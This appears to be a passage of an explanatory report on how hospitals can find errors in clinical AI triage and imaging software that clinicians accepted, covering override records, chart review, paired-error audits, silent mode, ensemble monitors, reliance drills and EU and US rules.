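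The hospital might still learn of such misses if somebody examines every patient with equal care. In the lung clot study, unflagged scans kept their place in the queue, and radiologists still read them. In 1.6% of all scans, the radiologists diagnosed a clot where the software had found none, which accounted for about 15% of the clots they diagnosed. But this figure leaves out clots that both the radiologist and the software missed. Radiologists may also look less carefully when the software finds nothing, as readers did in the eye-tracking study of mammograms.

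Emergency department staff don't have to reassess every patient who doesn't trigger a sepsis alert. If a nurse later suspects sepsis in one of these patients and starts treatment, that will appear in the patient's notes but not in a count of dismissed alerts.

### Wrong overrides and wrong clicks

An override may also be the clinician's mistake. Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, used similar software from Aidoc on 32,501 scans for lung clots, and the software agreed with the radiologists on 97.8% of them. Experts reviewed the disagreements, about 700 in all, and found that the radiologists were right in 88.7% and the software in 11.3% (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). If Northwell had counted every disagreement as a software error, it would have been wrong about one time in nine.

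The experts' verdicts weren't fixed, either. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) reports that the team put the software's share at 23% when it presented the study at a conference in December 2024. Northwell's result also doesn't carry over to other departments. In the experiment with images of the ear, clinicians were right in only 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected the AI's advice. Whether most overrides are corrections or mistakes may depend on the task and the people.

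Even a majority of clinicians can be wrong to disagree with the AI. The Sentinel agent rated 17 home readings much more urgent than the clinicians did, and a majority of the clinicians had called nine of these "not an issue". Kim and colleagues report that the two physicians who re-examined the readings never chose that label, though both had seen the agent's reasoning.

Sometimes the record of whether people agreed with the AI is wrong. Radiologists usually write reports in their own words, so some hospitals add a button to record whether they agree with the AI. In *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, Balci describes a test by Geraldine Dean, a radiology AI lead in the NHS, and her team. The radiologists and the AI were known to agree in every test case, but the radiologists' clicks showed agreement in only 70%.

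This figure may be unreliable because it comes from a webinar, and Balci, who writes for a company that sells monitoring software, neither names a published study nor gives the number of cases. But an error of that size would make the button almost useless for finding mistakes. If nurses in the vigilant department wrongly recorded 30% of their 922 agreements as disagreements, they would add 277 false overrides to the 78 real ones.

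Triage software that recommends a level avoids this problem, because the hospital can compare the recommendation with the level the nurse enters. But if nurses can move a patient by only one level, the record of overrides can still understate how far they disagreed with the software. A nurse could also keep choosing different complaints from the menu until the software recommends the level they want, and the record would then show no override.

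Staff may also avoid recording a disagreement because they fear the consequences. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports on a discussion at a European radiology congress about a pilot project that would let radiologists reject wrong AI findings within their imaging software. Some audience members worried that a hospital could use a disagreement with the AI against the radiologist. Sergey Morozov, one of the session's leaders, stressed that someone also has to check the findings radiologists reject.

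### Retraining on accepted advice

Developers can update a model with new cases from the hospitals that use it. If they treat the nurse's final triage level as the right answer, every error the nurse accepted becomes an example of correct triage. Per 1,000 patients, the new data would include 40 of the model's own errors, marked as correct, from the vigilant department and 140 from the trusting one. It would also include 18 new mistakes from nurses who overrode correct advice.

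The same shortcut would distort any test that compared the software with the nurses' final levels. The software would appear to be 92.2% accurate in both departments, because the nurses in each agreed with it for 922 of 1,000 patients. Its real accuracy is 90% in the vigilant department and 80% in the trusting one.

Developers could instead retrain the model only on overrides that experts have confirmed. This would avoid teaching it wrong answers, but it might do little for patients. Suppose the vigilant department's developers eliminate half of the 60 errors that nurses had been catching. The software's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, and overrides fall from 78 to about 49. The nurses save some time, but they were already correcting the errors that have disappeared, and the 40 errors they accept remain.

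Amoei and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a model improves on average but a larger share of its errors fall on cases that clinicians also get wrong. Retraining on overrides could cause this, because it corrects only the errors that clinicians notice. The model would then score higher on a standard accuracy test but be less useful as a second opinion.

The University of York reports that hospital records did not contain the triage assessments that developers needed to train and test the DAISY triage robot. *Autonomous Emergency Triage Support System* (Ashaolu, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which an emergency clinician on the team invented 6,237 patients. The team's medical expert then checked every report and found that 81.74% of DAISY's assessments were correct. Checking every report revealed the other 18% without anyone having to override them. The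 test was limited, however, because the patients were invented and the expert belonged to the team that built the system.

### How triage changes the outcomes used to judge it

Training a model on what later happened to patients, as TriageGO's developers did, can keep it from copying nurses' mistakes. But the triage level affects what happens to a patient, so the outcome is not an independent check on whether that level was right.

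Suppose the software puts a woman with a fever at level 4, and the nurse overrides it with level 2 because the woman might have sepsis. She gets treatment early and recovers, so the override looks unnecessary if the hospital judges urgency by deaths and intensive care admissions. If the nurse had accepted level 4, the woman might have waited three hours and ended up in intensive care, and the hospital would have counted level 4 as an error. Judging by outcomes can therefore make good overrides look like mistakes, and it reveals accepted errors mainly when they harm someone.

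Patients given a more urgent triage level also get more tests, which can produce findings that seem to justify the level. A less urgent level can hide a mistake. If a man at level 4 goes home without tests, then has a heart attack and goes to another hospital, the first hospital's record still shows a minor complaint. Caplan, in *The Medical AI Safety Checklist Clinicians Need*, makes the related point that a model trained on completed tests may do badly at deciding who should be tested.

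Moving patients between levels can also change the outcome rates at each level, even if every patient gets the same care. Suppose a hospital admits 30 of its 100 patients at level 3 and 5 of its 100 at level 4. New software moves 20 patients from level 3 to level 4, and the hospital still admits 3 of them. The admission rate at level 3 rises from 30% to 34%, because the remaining patients are sicker on average, and the rate at level 4 rises from 5% to 7%. Both rates rise even though the hospital admits the same 35 people as before.

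Something like this may have happened in Ontario after emergency departments adopted a decision-support tool called eCTAS. *Influence of electronic triage decision-support on hospital admission* compared six months of visits after the change with the same six months a year earlier. Nurses assigned less urgent triage levels to more patients, and the admission rates within levels changed, but those rates can't show whether the new levels were more appropriate.

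Other outcomes are just as hard to interpret. *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* gives the example of length of stay, which is short both for a child with a minor injury and for one who goes straight to emergency surgery. In the lung clot study, some patients had a second scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't found. In 54% of those second scans, the radiologist and the software agreed there was no clot. The first radiologist may have been wrong, or the clot may have cleared with treatment.

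### Errors that came to light at inquests

Some errors that staff accepted are discovered only when a patient dies and a coroner investigates. Coroners in England must send a report if they believe that others could die unless somebody acts. Several of these reports concern NHS Pathways, software that staff use to question people who call the emergency number 999 or the health line 111. It uses fixed rules rather than a trained model, but its errors can be missed in the same way because staff usually act on the urgency category it produces.

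According to Healthcare IT News' *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls*, a Health Service Journal investigation found that coroners had linked 11 deaths to concerns about NHS Pathways in reports since 2015. After deaths in 2014 and 2015, for instance, coroners asked for changes to how the software handled agonal breathing, which is laboured breathing that often leads to cardiac arrest.

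The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *James Masheter* report describes three further calls to the ambulance service on one evening in March 2024, all placed in category 3, two levels below the most urgent. Ambulances were in short supply that night. The crew arrived at 8:10 the next morning and found Masheter dead. The coroner raised concerns about the standard questions in NHS Pathways. If staff accepted the category each time, a count of overrides would not include his case.

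Another inquest compared two triage systems. Theo Tuikubulau's mother had told call handlers that his lips were "a little blue" and that he was fighting for every breath. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau* report, this information led to category 1, the most urgent, in a rival system, MPDS, but category 2 in NHS Pathways. The difference exposed a possible error without staff having to override the software, though it doesn't prove which category was right.

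An inquest can also identify an error without finding that it caused the death. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Kenneth Cully Prevention of future deaths report* (2026), the coroner found that the call should have become category 1 when Cully, who was bleeding catastrophically, stopped responding. A clinician had tried to reach him but couldn't, because the phone line was still open. The coroner did not find that a higher category would have saved him, because the nearest available ambulance was too far away.

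Inquests find errors that nobody overrode, but they can't show how common such errors are. Inquests cover only certain deaths, often years later, and leave out dangerous delays that patients survived.

### The argument over the clinician as final safeguard

Override records matter because official guidance relies on clinicians to catch AI errors. In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. He argues that this makes clinicians the "final guarantors" of safety and shifts responsibility to them from the developers. The recommendation assumes that clinicians who are already short of time can also reliably find mistakes in complex software.

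Toro-Tobon gives the example of a doctor who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it harmless, while the AI flags it as probably cancerous. If the doctor follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, justify it and reassure the patient. If the AI was right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable.

Anything that makes overriding harder lowers d in the formula. The hospital then corrects fewer errors and also records fewer, so the software looks better even as the safeguard weakens. In triage, a nurse who doubts an alert may have to challenge a senior colleague as well as the software. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse in Nevada whose charge nurse, prompted by a sepsis alert, told him to start intravenous fluids immediately.

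Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) share Toro-Tobon's doubts. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, they argue that human watchfulness is unreliable and propose designs to support it. In a Lancet viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues go further, describing much of this oversight as "symbolic rather than substantive".

Nurses' checks are still a useful safeguard in both invented departments, although they can't guarantee safety. Nurses correct 60 errors per 1,000 patients and introduce 18, a net reduction of 42. This lowers the number of wrong triage levels from 100 to 58 in the vigilant department and from 200 to 158 in the trusting one.

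Human checks help less as software gets better. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people who had access to the same AI. The vigilant nurses would add more errors than they removed once the software was wrong for fewer than about 3% of patients. Their checks might still be worth keeping if the nurses mostly caught heart attacks and their mistakes mostly sent patients with sprained ankles ahead too early. But a hospital can't tell from its overrides whether checks add more errors than they remove, because the overrides don't show how often the software is wrong.

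If hospitals rely on clinicians for oversight, they have to make it possible. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a paper by van de Sande and colleagues that sets four conditions for meaningful oversight: clinicians must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene. A triage nurse with three to five minutes per patient may not have time to assess the output, and one who can change a triage level by only one step cannot fully intervene.

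The legal scholar Nicholson Price proposes narrower roles for clinicians, with training and support, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In the longer run, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as a tool that can work without constant supervision. This would put more of the burden of proof on developers. It would also leave fewer overrides to count, so hospitals would need another way to find errors.

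### What an override record can show

Override records are still worth keeping, mainly because they can reveal a problem quickly. Suppose an update makes the software read Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius and treat healthy patients as dangerously feverish. Nurses would notice, and overrides would jump the same morning, whereas data on deaths and admissions might take weeks to show a problem. Reviewing overrides can also help individual patients. At Northwell, experts could correct the report when they found that the software had been right about a clot and the radiologist wrong.

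Overrides can also show which part of a triage system needs attention. In *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care*, nurses overruled the system for 1,714 of 16,735 children. The system had recommended "very urgent" for 735 of these children, and the nurses lowered the category for 720 of them. Fever was often involved. This gives the system's designers a specific rule to examine, though it doesn't prove that the system was too cautious about feverish children.

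The largest set of triage overrides here comes from a Canadian emergency department where software calculated a level and nurses could change it. Nurses changed the level for 19,566 of 229,744 patients (8.5%), usually to a more urgent one, according to Physician's Weekly. Among patients whose level was changed, those the nurses put at levels 4 and 5 had fewer deaths, intensive care consultations and admissions than those the software had put there. Those the nurses put at levels 1 and 2 had at least as many of these outcomes as those the software had put there.

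This suggests that the nurses usually had good reason to change the level. Admissions are weaker evidence than deaths, because a doctor may be more willing to admit a patient whom a nurse has put at level 2. The comparison also leaves out the other 210,178 patients, whose levels the nurses did not change, so counting overrides can't show how many of them, if any, the software got wrong.

Nurses may also have left most levels unchanged because the levels were right. Good software should produce high agreement. Suppose software is wrong for 1% of patients, and nurses override 60% of its wrong recommendations and 2% of its right ones. Per 1,000 patients, they make about 26 overrides, of which 6 are justified, and accept 4 errors. Software that is wrong for 10% of patients would leave the same record if nurses overrode 6% of its wrong recommendations and 2.2% of its right ones, but they would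 accept 94 errors.

A hospital that carefully reviews its overrides can therefore use them to set a minimum for the number of errors the software made. In the vigilant and trusting departments, the software was wrong for at least 60 of every 1,000 patients. To estimate the total, each hospital also needs to know what share of wrong recommendations its nurses catch, which requires evidence about the patients whose recommendations nobody overrode.

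## How can a hospital find the errors that override records miss?

A hospital can find accepted errors by having experienced clinicians re-triage a random sample of patients whose recommendations nobody overrode, using the patients' records. In the override example, nurses accept 922 of every 1,000 recommendations in both departments. Of these, 40 are wrong in the vigilant department and 140 in the trusting one. If each department reviews 200 of its 922, the reviewers should find about 9 errors in the vigilant department and about 30 in the trusting one.

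| | Vigilant department | Trusting department |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 200 reviews | 9 | 30 |
| Estimated accepted errors per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval) | 41 (22 to 77) | 138 (99 to 190) |
| Estimated share of the software's errors that nurses catch | 59% (44% to 73%) | 30% (24% to 38%) |

The intervals don't overlap, although the two departments have identical override records. Each hospital can also estimate its software's total error rate by adding the accepted errors to the 60 that nurses corrected.

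Reviewers shouldn't see the recommended level, the nurse's level or what happened to the patient later, because any of these could sway them. The hospital should also mix in some patients whose nurses overrode the software, so reviewers can't assume the nurse and the software agreed.

Even blinded reviewers make mistakes, and because most of the charts they read will have the correct triage level, many of the errors they report may be false. Suppose they recognise every wrong level but also mark 5% of the right ones as wrong. In the vigilant department, they would report about 18 errors in 200 charts, and only 9 would be real. A second independent reviewer, with a third to settle disagreements, would remove many of the false errors. If two people each spend ten minutes on every chart, 200 charts take about 67 hours of reviewer time.

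Chart review can't find errors that come from an inaccurate chart. If the nurse misheard the complaint, the reviewer reads the same wrong complaint and will probably agree with the triage level. To catch these errors, a second nurse would have to reassess a few randomly chosen patients in the waiting room.

### Rare harms and gradual changes

Suppose one accepted recommendation in 1,000 puts a patient with a heart attack at level 4. A review of 200 charts has an 82% chance of including no such patient, so finding none is weak reassurance. The hospital would have to review about 3,000 charts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

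For a serious harm that affects about 1% of cases, Amoei and colleagues suggest reviewing about 1,000 cases, which should include about ten examples. They call this a minimum for detecting the harm, but too few cases to measure its rate precisely. Finding ten examples in 1,000 cases would be compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 1.8%.

Reviewers can find more dangerous errors by checking the cases where they are likely. Suppose 10,000 accepted recommendations include ten dangerous errors, eight of them among 1,000 patients who had chest pain or trouble breathing but were assigned level 3 or below. Reviewing those 1,000 patients would find eight errors, while reviewing 1,000 patients at random would find about one. But the hospital would still need a random sample to find kinds of error nobody had thought to look for.

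A hospital also needs many reviews to notice that care is getting worse. In the earlier example where nurses came to trust the software more, overrides halved and accepted errors rose from 40 to 70 per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the hospital would need about 1,000 reviews before the change and 1,000 after.

Dolin, Li and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that hospitals should answer such questions with formal statistical tests, designed to need as few expert judgements as possible. They want separate tests for a change in the data and a fall in the model's performance. A hospital can see from its records alone that its patients have become older, but it usually needs experts to show that the software has become less accurate.

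### The paired-error audit

Random review can't show whether nurses would have made the same errors without the model's advice. Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit, in which the clinician and the model judge the same cases independently.

The clinician first records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case has one of four results. The table shows these results for the researchers' invented example of 1,000 cases.

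| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The model could help with the 80 cases that only the clinician got wrong. Overreliance could do harm in the 60 that only the model got wrong, because the clinician would have been right without the model. In the other 15, both were wrong, so neither could have corrected the other.

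The evaluators then compare those 15 shared errors with the number expected by chance. The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about 7 in 1,000. The observed rate is 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%), about twice as high. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the chance rate, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm.

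A limit of 1.2 may be too strict, because some cases are hard for both the clinician and the model. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases are hard, and the clinician gets 30% of them wrong and the model 25%. On the other 800, the clinician gets 35 wrong and the model 25. The totals are again 95 and 75. Even if the two sets of errors are unrelated within each group, about 16 errors will be shared, roughly the number in the example. Amoei and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for different kinds of case, which would help to reveal this effect.

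A model that fails the test could still be useful. In the example, it was right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician got wrong. If its errors had been unrelated to the clinician's, it would have been right in about 88, so the overlap leaves eight fewer possible corrections per 1,000 cases.

The audit also needs a very large sample. The researchers calculated that a clinician and a model with unrelated errors would pass the audit only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000. In 1,000 cases, they would share about seven errors by chance, but they would pass only if they shared two or fewer, because the whole confidence interval must fall below the limit. At ten minutes per case, reviewing 20,000 cases would take one person about two years of full-time work.

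Amoei and colleagues say they know of no published audit of this kind comparing unaided clinicians with a language model on a hospital's own cases. The closest evidence they cite is a study by Zöller and colleagues that compared physicians and language models on 2,133 vignettes. The models' errors were more similar to each other than to the physicians' errors. This suggests that a doctor may be a better check on a model than a second model, but vignettes can't show how much errors overlap at a particular hospital.

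Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because the first stage measures only what clinicians and the model could each correct in principle. In triage, the repeat would show how many of the 60 errors that only the model made are accepted by nurses. If nurses already choose a level before seeing the advice, the record will contain both independent judgements for every patient, and the only extra work is deciding who was right.

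### Silent mode

A hospital can also collect independent judgements by running the software on real patients in silent mode, without showing staff its output. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a system that a Stanford team built for this purpose. The team ran twelve models silently inside the hospital's live electronic record, and the models made predictions when clinicians clicked certain buttons.

Live data can expose faults that a test on old records would miss. For example, a model may have learned from complete records, but at triage the nurse may not have entered the temperature yet. Silent mode also shows how often the software and the nurse disagree when neither has influenced the other. Experts still have to review some cases where the software and the nurse agree, because both may be wrong.

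The Royal College of Radiologists (2026) gives an example in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* of software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The hospital first runs the software in "shadow mode", the college's term for silent mode. Experts count the collapsed lungs that the software found but the original report missed, then divide by the total number of confirmed cases. The result shows how much the software could add to human reading.

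The college suggests repeating the audit once radiologists can see the software's findings. The more detailed version of the audit searches reports by computer, and experts examine only the cases where the software and the report disagree. It counts agreement as correct, so, like a count of overrides, it misses cases where both are wrong.

Suppose 50 patients have a collapsed lung and the software finds 40. In silent mode, radiologists find those 40 and 8 of the 10 that the software missed. The audit counts the 48 cases found and puts the software's sensitivity at 83%. After launch, the radiologists trust the software more and find only 4 of the 10 it missed. The audit now counts 44 cases and puts sensitivity at 91%. The software's true sensitivity is still 80%, but it appears to have improved because the radiologists miss more cases.

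Silent mode can't show how staff will respond to wrong advice. During silent mode, patients get none of the software's benefits. The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if the hidden output identifies an emergency that the nurse missed. The results apply only to the version tested.

When software is updated, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same patients. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit of software that measures lung nodules, in which two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. When the counts for a scan differ, at least one must be wrong, so the comparison reveals errors even if no radiologist objected to either result.

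### Tracking what happens to patients

Some accepted errors become visible when a patient gets worse. A hospital can look for patients assigned to level 4 or 5 who went to intensive care, came back within 72 hours or died soon after their visit. A clinician then reads each chart to judge whether the triage level was wrong given what the nurse could have known.

Reviewing the charts of patients who return within 72 hours finds dangerous under-triage more efficiently than random review. Suppose 10,000 accepted recommendations include ten dangerous errors, and five of those patients return within 72 hours. If 4% of all patients return, as at Mayo Clinic Arizona, reviewers have 400 charts to read and can find five errors. A random sample of 400 would probably contain none. The hospital could shorten the list by reviewing only patients it admitted on their return, but it would miss some errors.

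Outcome tracking finds almost no over-triage, because a patient who was seen sooner than necessary usually does well. It also misses under-triaged patients who recovered anyway or went to another hospital. And because triage changes the care a patient gets, a death or a return visit doesn't prove that the triage level was wrong. The five errors in the example are therefore a minimum count, not an error rate.

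The main difficulty is connecting each recommendation to what happened days later. *AI Monitoring*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, warns that this takes a lot of work and that most health systems don't have the staff or money to do it comprehensively. The guide describes a model for predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital. It scored high on the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return.

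Results can also vary without any lasting change in the software. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a model for diagnosing COVID-19 that hospital staff monitored for 19 weeks after launch. When the model compared a patient who had the disease with one who didn't, it rated the infected patient as the more likely case about 70% of the time, but this figure varied from 66% to 74%. A hospital that looked only at the worst few weeks might have concluded that the model was failing.

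### An ensemble that monitors brain scan software

Patient outcomes arrive too late to help the patient in front of the doctor. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested a monitor for commercial software that detects bleeding in the brain. The monitor could warn a radiologist while they read the scan. It compares the software's answer with those of five models that the Stanford team trained to do the same job. The radiologist can have more confidence in the software's answer when more of the five models agree with it. The monitor doesn't need access to the software's inner workings, which vendors usually keep secret.

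The table gives the results for 2,919 scans.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The 138 scans on which the software and the monitor failed together make up 23% of the software's 592 errors, although Fang and colleagues describe them as a small percentage of all scans. For these scans, the monitor would have signalled to the radiologist to be more confident in a wrong answer. The reported accuracy figures suggest that 117 of the 138 were bleeds that the software missed. Many were very small, so they may also be the hardest for radiologists to see.

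The monitor issues a warning if the software reports a bleed and no more than two of the five models agree, or if it reports no bleed and none of the models agree. Radiologists can then ignore most minor disagreements, but they also get no warning about some of the 454 errors in the table.

The value of the warnings depends on how common bleeds are. With bleeds in 5% of scans, the warnings could improve accuracy by 38% in relative terms when the software reported a bleed, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. When the software reported no bleed, the possible gain was only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the warnings aren't worthwhile in that situation. But because a missed bleed can kill and a false alarm requires only a second look at a scan, a hospital might reasonably accept several false alarms for each bleed it finds.

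These gains depend on radiologists correcting every error they are warned about. The study did not test how radiologists respond to warnings, and the experiments on overreliance give reason to doubt that they would always correct the error.

Building the monitor takes a lot of work because each use needs its own set of labelled examples. The team had 18,370 scans for training and found little benefit from using more than about 10,000. But *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, the team's policy brief (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), puts that limit at roughly a quarter of the scans, or about 4,600. The brief also reports that the monitor performed differently across gender, age and racial groups.

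A similar monitor for triage could also miss errors caused by gaps in the electronic record. Five models that read the same record as the triage software would not have the ECG or a description of the patient's grey face, so they could all choose level 3 for the same reason the software did.

### Planting mistakes on purpose

A hospital can most directly learn how many wrong recommendations nurses catch by deliberately giving them some. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange et al., 2024) proposes doing this during ordinary work. In a reliance drill, investigators secretly alter the AI's advice to include a mistake that the user could have avoided without the AI. Users pass if they notice the mistake and reject it. Companies test their employees in a similar way by sending them fake scam emails.

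Investigators choose a mistake to plant that is significant but not too obvious, then assess the risks. After the drill, they check for harm, explain to staff what happened, and give a warning or more training to those who failed. In the researchers' medical example, an AI system drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a planted error. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the email system blocks it.

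Drills estimate d, the chance that a nurse overrides wrong advice. Suppose nurses in the trusting department catch 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%. The hospital already knows that they make 60 justified overrides per 1,000 patients. If those 60 are 30% of the software's errors, the software makes 200 errors per 1,000 patients and nurses accept 140 of them. With only 40 drills, though, the catch rate could be from 18% to 45%, so nurses could be accepting between about 70 and 270 errors per 1,000 patients.

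The estimate is also wrong if planted errors are easier or harder to catch than real ones. If nurses catch 60 real errors, and that is only 30% of the total, they have accepted 140. But if they catch 60% of the planted errors, the hospital will estimate that they accepted only 40. Investigators could reduce this problem by planting mistakes the software has actually made.

A department that sees 200 patients a day and plants one error per 1,000 patients would run 73 drills a year. With 40 nurses, that averages fewer than two each, so the hospital could use the results to assess the department but not to judge any one nurse fairly.

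Hunter and colleagues report no measured benefit from the drills. They propose a trial with at least 150 medical students, some of whom would get one or two drills with feedback while answering questions. The experiments by Qazi, Dratsch and others also used planted errors, but they measured overreliance and did not test whether repeated drills reduce it.

The ethical objection is that a hospital would knowingly give false advice about a patient who has not agreed to take part. In triage, a false level 4 for a heart attack could delay care by minutes, even if the software corrected it as soon as the nurse accepted it. The nurse might also keep thinking of the patient as a minor case after the correction. Any benefit from the drill would go mostly to later patients rather than to the one put at risk.

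Drills also deceive staff, and Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that employees may become anxious about being tricked at any moment or start to reject good advice. A nurse who suspects a drill when the software recommends level 1 could delay care for someone who needs it at once. The researchers suggest that managers avoid running drills during emergencies and let some doctors suspend the drills, but a triage nurse often can't tell which patient is an emergency until after the assessment. They say that if the risk is too high, drills belong in a separate training environment.

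For emergency triage, testing nurses offline seems better than testing them during real work. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that staff practise overriding incorrect results away from patients. Nurses may be more alert when they know it's an exercise, so they probably catch a larger share of errors than they would in real work. In radiology, a hospital could keep some surprise more safely by adding an old scan with a known diagnosis and a wrong AI result to the reading queue. No current patient would depend on the answer, though patients in the queue would wait slightly longer for their results.

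### What guidance and law require

The Royal College of Radiologists comes closest to recommending that hospitals check AI advice that clinicians accepted. It says hospitals should regularly compare AI output with a reference standard where possible, ideally laboratory findings or the patient's final outcome. It also allows the radiologist's report as the standard, but if the radiologist saw the AI's answer before writing the report, the comparison can miss errors the radiologist accepted.

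The college's simpler audit for collapsed lungs avoids part of this problem. Reviewers check every X-ray that the software marked positive, whether or not the radiologist agreed, so they can find false alarms that the radiologist accepted. They don't check X-rays that the software marked normal, so they won't find a collapsed lung that both the software and the radiologist missed.

The college also recommends tracking how often staff and software disagree and suggests that a rise from 3% to 8% could prompt a review. A fall from 8% to 3% should prompt one too, because staff may have stopped checking.

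*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader framework used at Stanford Health Care. Its three principles are that a system should run properly, remain accurate and continue to benefit patients and clinicians. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. A plan could include a random review of accepted advice, but the three principles don't by themselves require one. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost of monitoring will be a problem for hospitals with fewer resources.

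In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance for manufacturers and its own staff that covers AI devices over their whole life, including after hospitals start using them. According to Amoei and colleagues, neither the FDA nor the World Health Organization tells hospitals how to measure whether clinicians and a model make the same errors. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

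Many hospitals do little checking of their own. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of the hospitals that did could not continuously detect changes in performance. A medical informatics chief interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* said that about five years earlier "we weren’t monitoring anything", and that the hospital had begun with annual checks.

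The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware that they may over-rely on the output, and to disregard or override it. The article does not require anyone to check a sample of the recommendations those people accept.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which come under Annex I.

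Emergency triage software can belong to both groups. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that Annex III covers systems that triage emergency patients. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a triage tool that is also a medical device must meet both sets of requirements, even if a clinician reviews its output. Such a tool therefore seems to face the oversight rules from December 2027, while software that only reads scans would usually have until August 2028. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the final version could differ.

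*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for placing the duty to make people aware of the bias on providers. It argues that this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes, and that the duty is hard to enforce. A provider might just put a warning in the manual, which wouldn't give nurses more time to check.

The Act's separate rules on monitoring after launch may prove more useful. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that hospitals and providers apply them by tracking late diagnoses, false negatives and how often physicians override the software, although these measures are not in the text of the law. To count false negatives accurately, a hospital would have to examine patients whom both the software and the nurse had judged not to be urgent.
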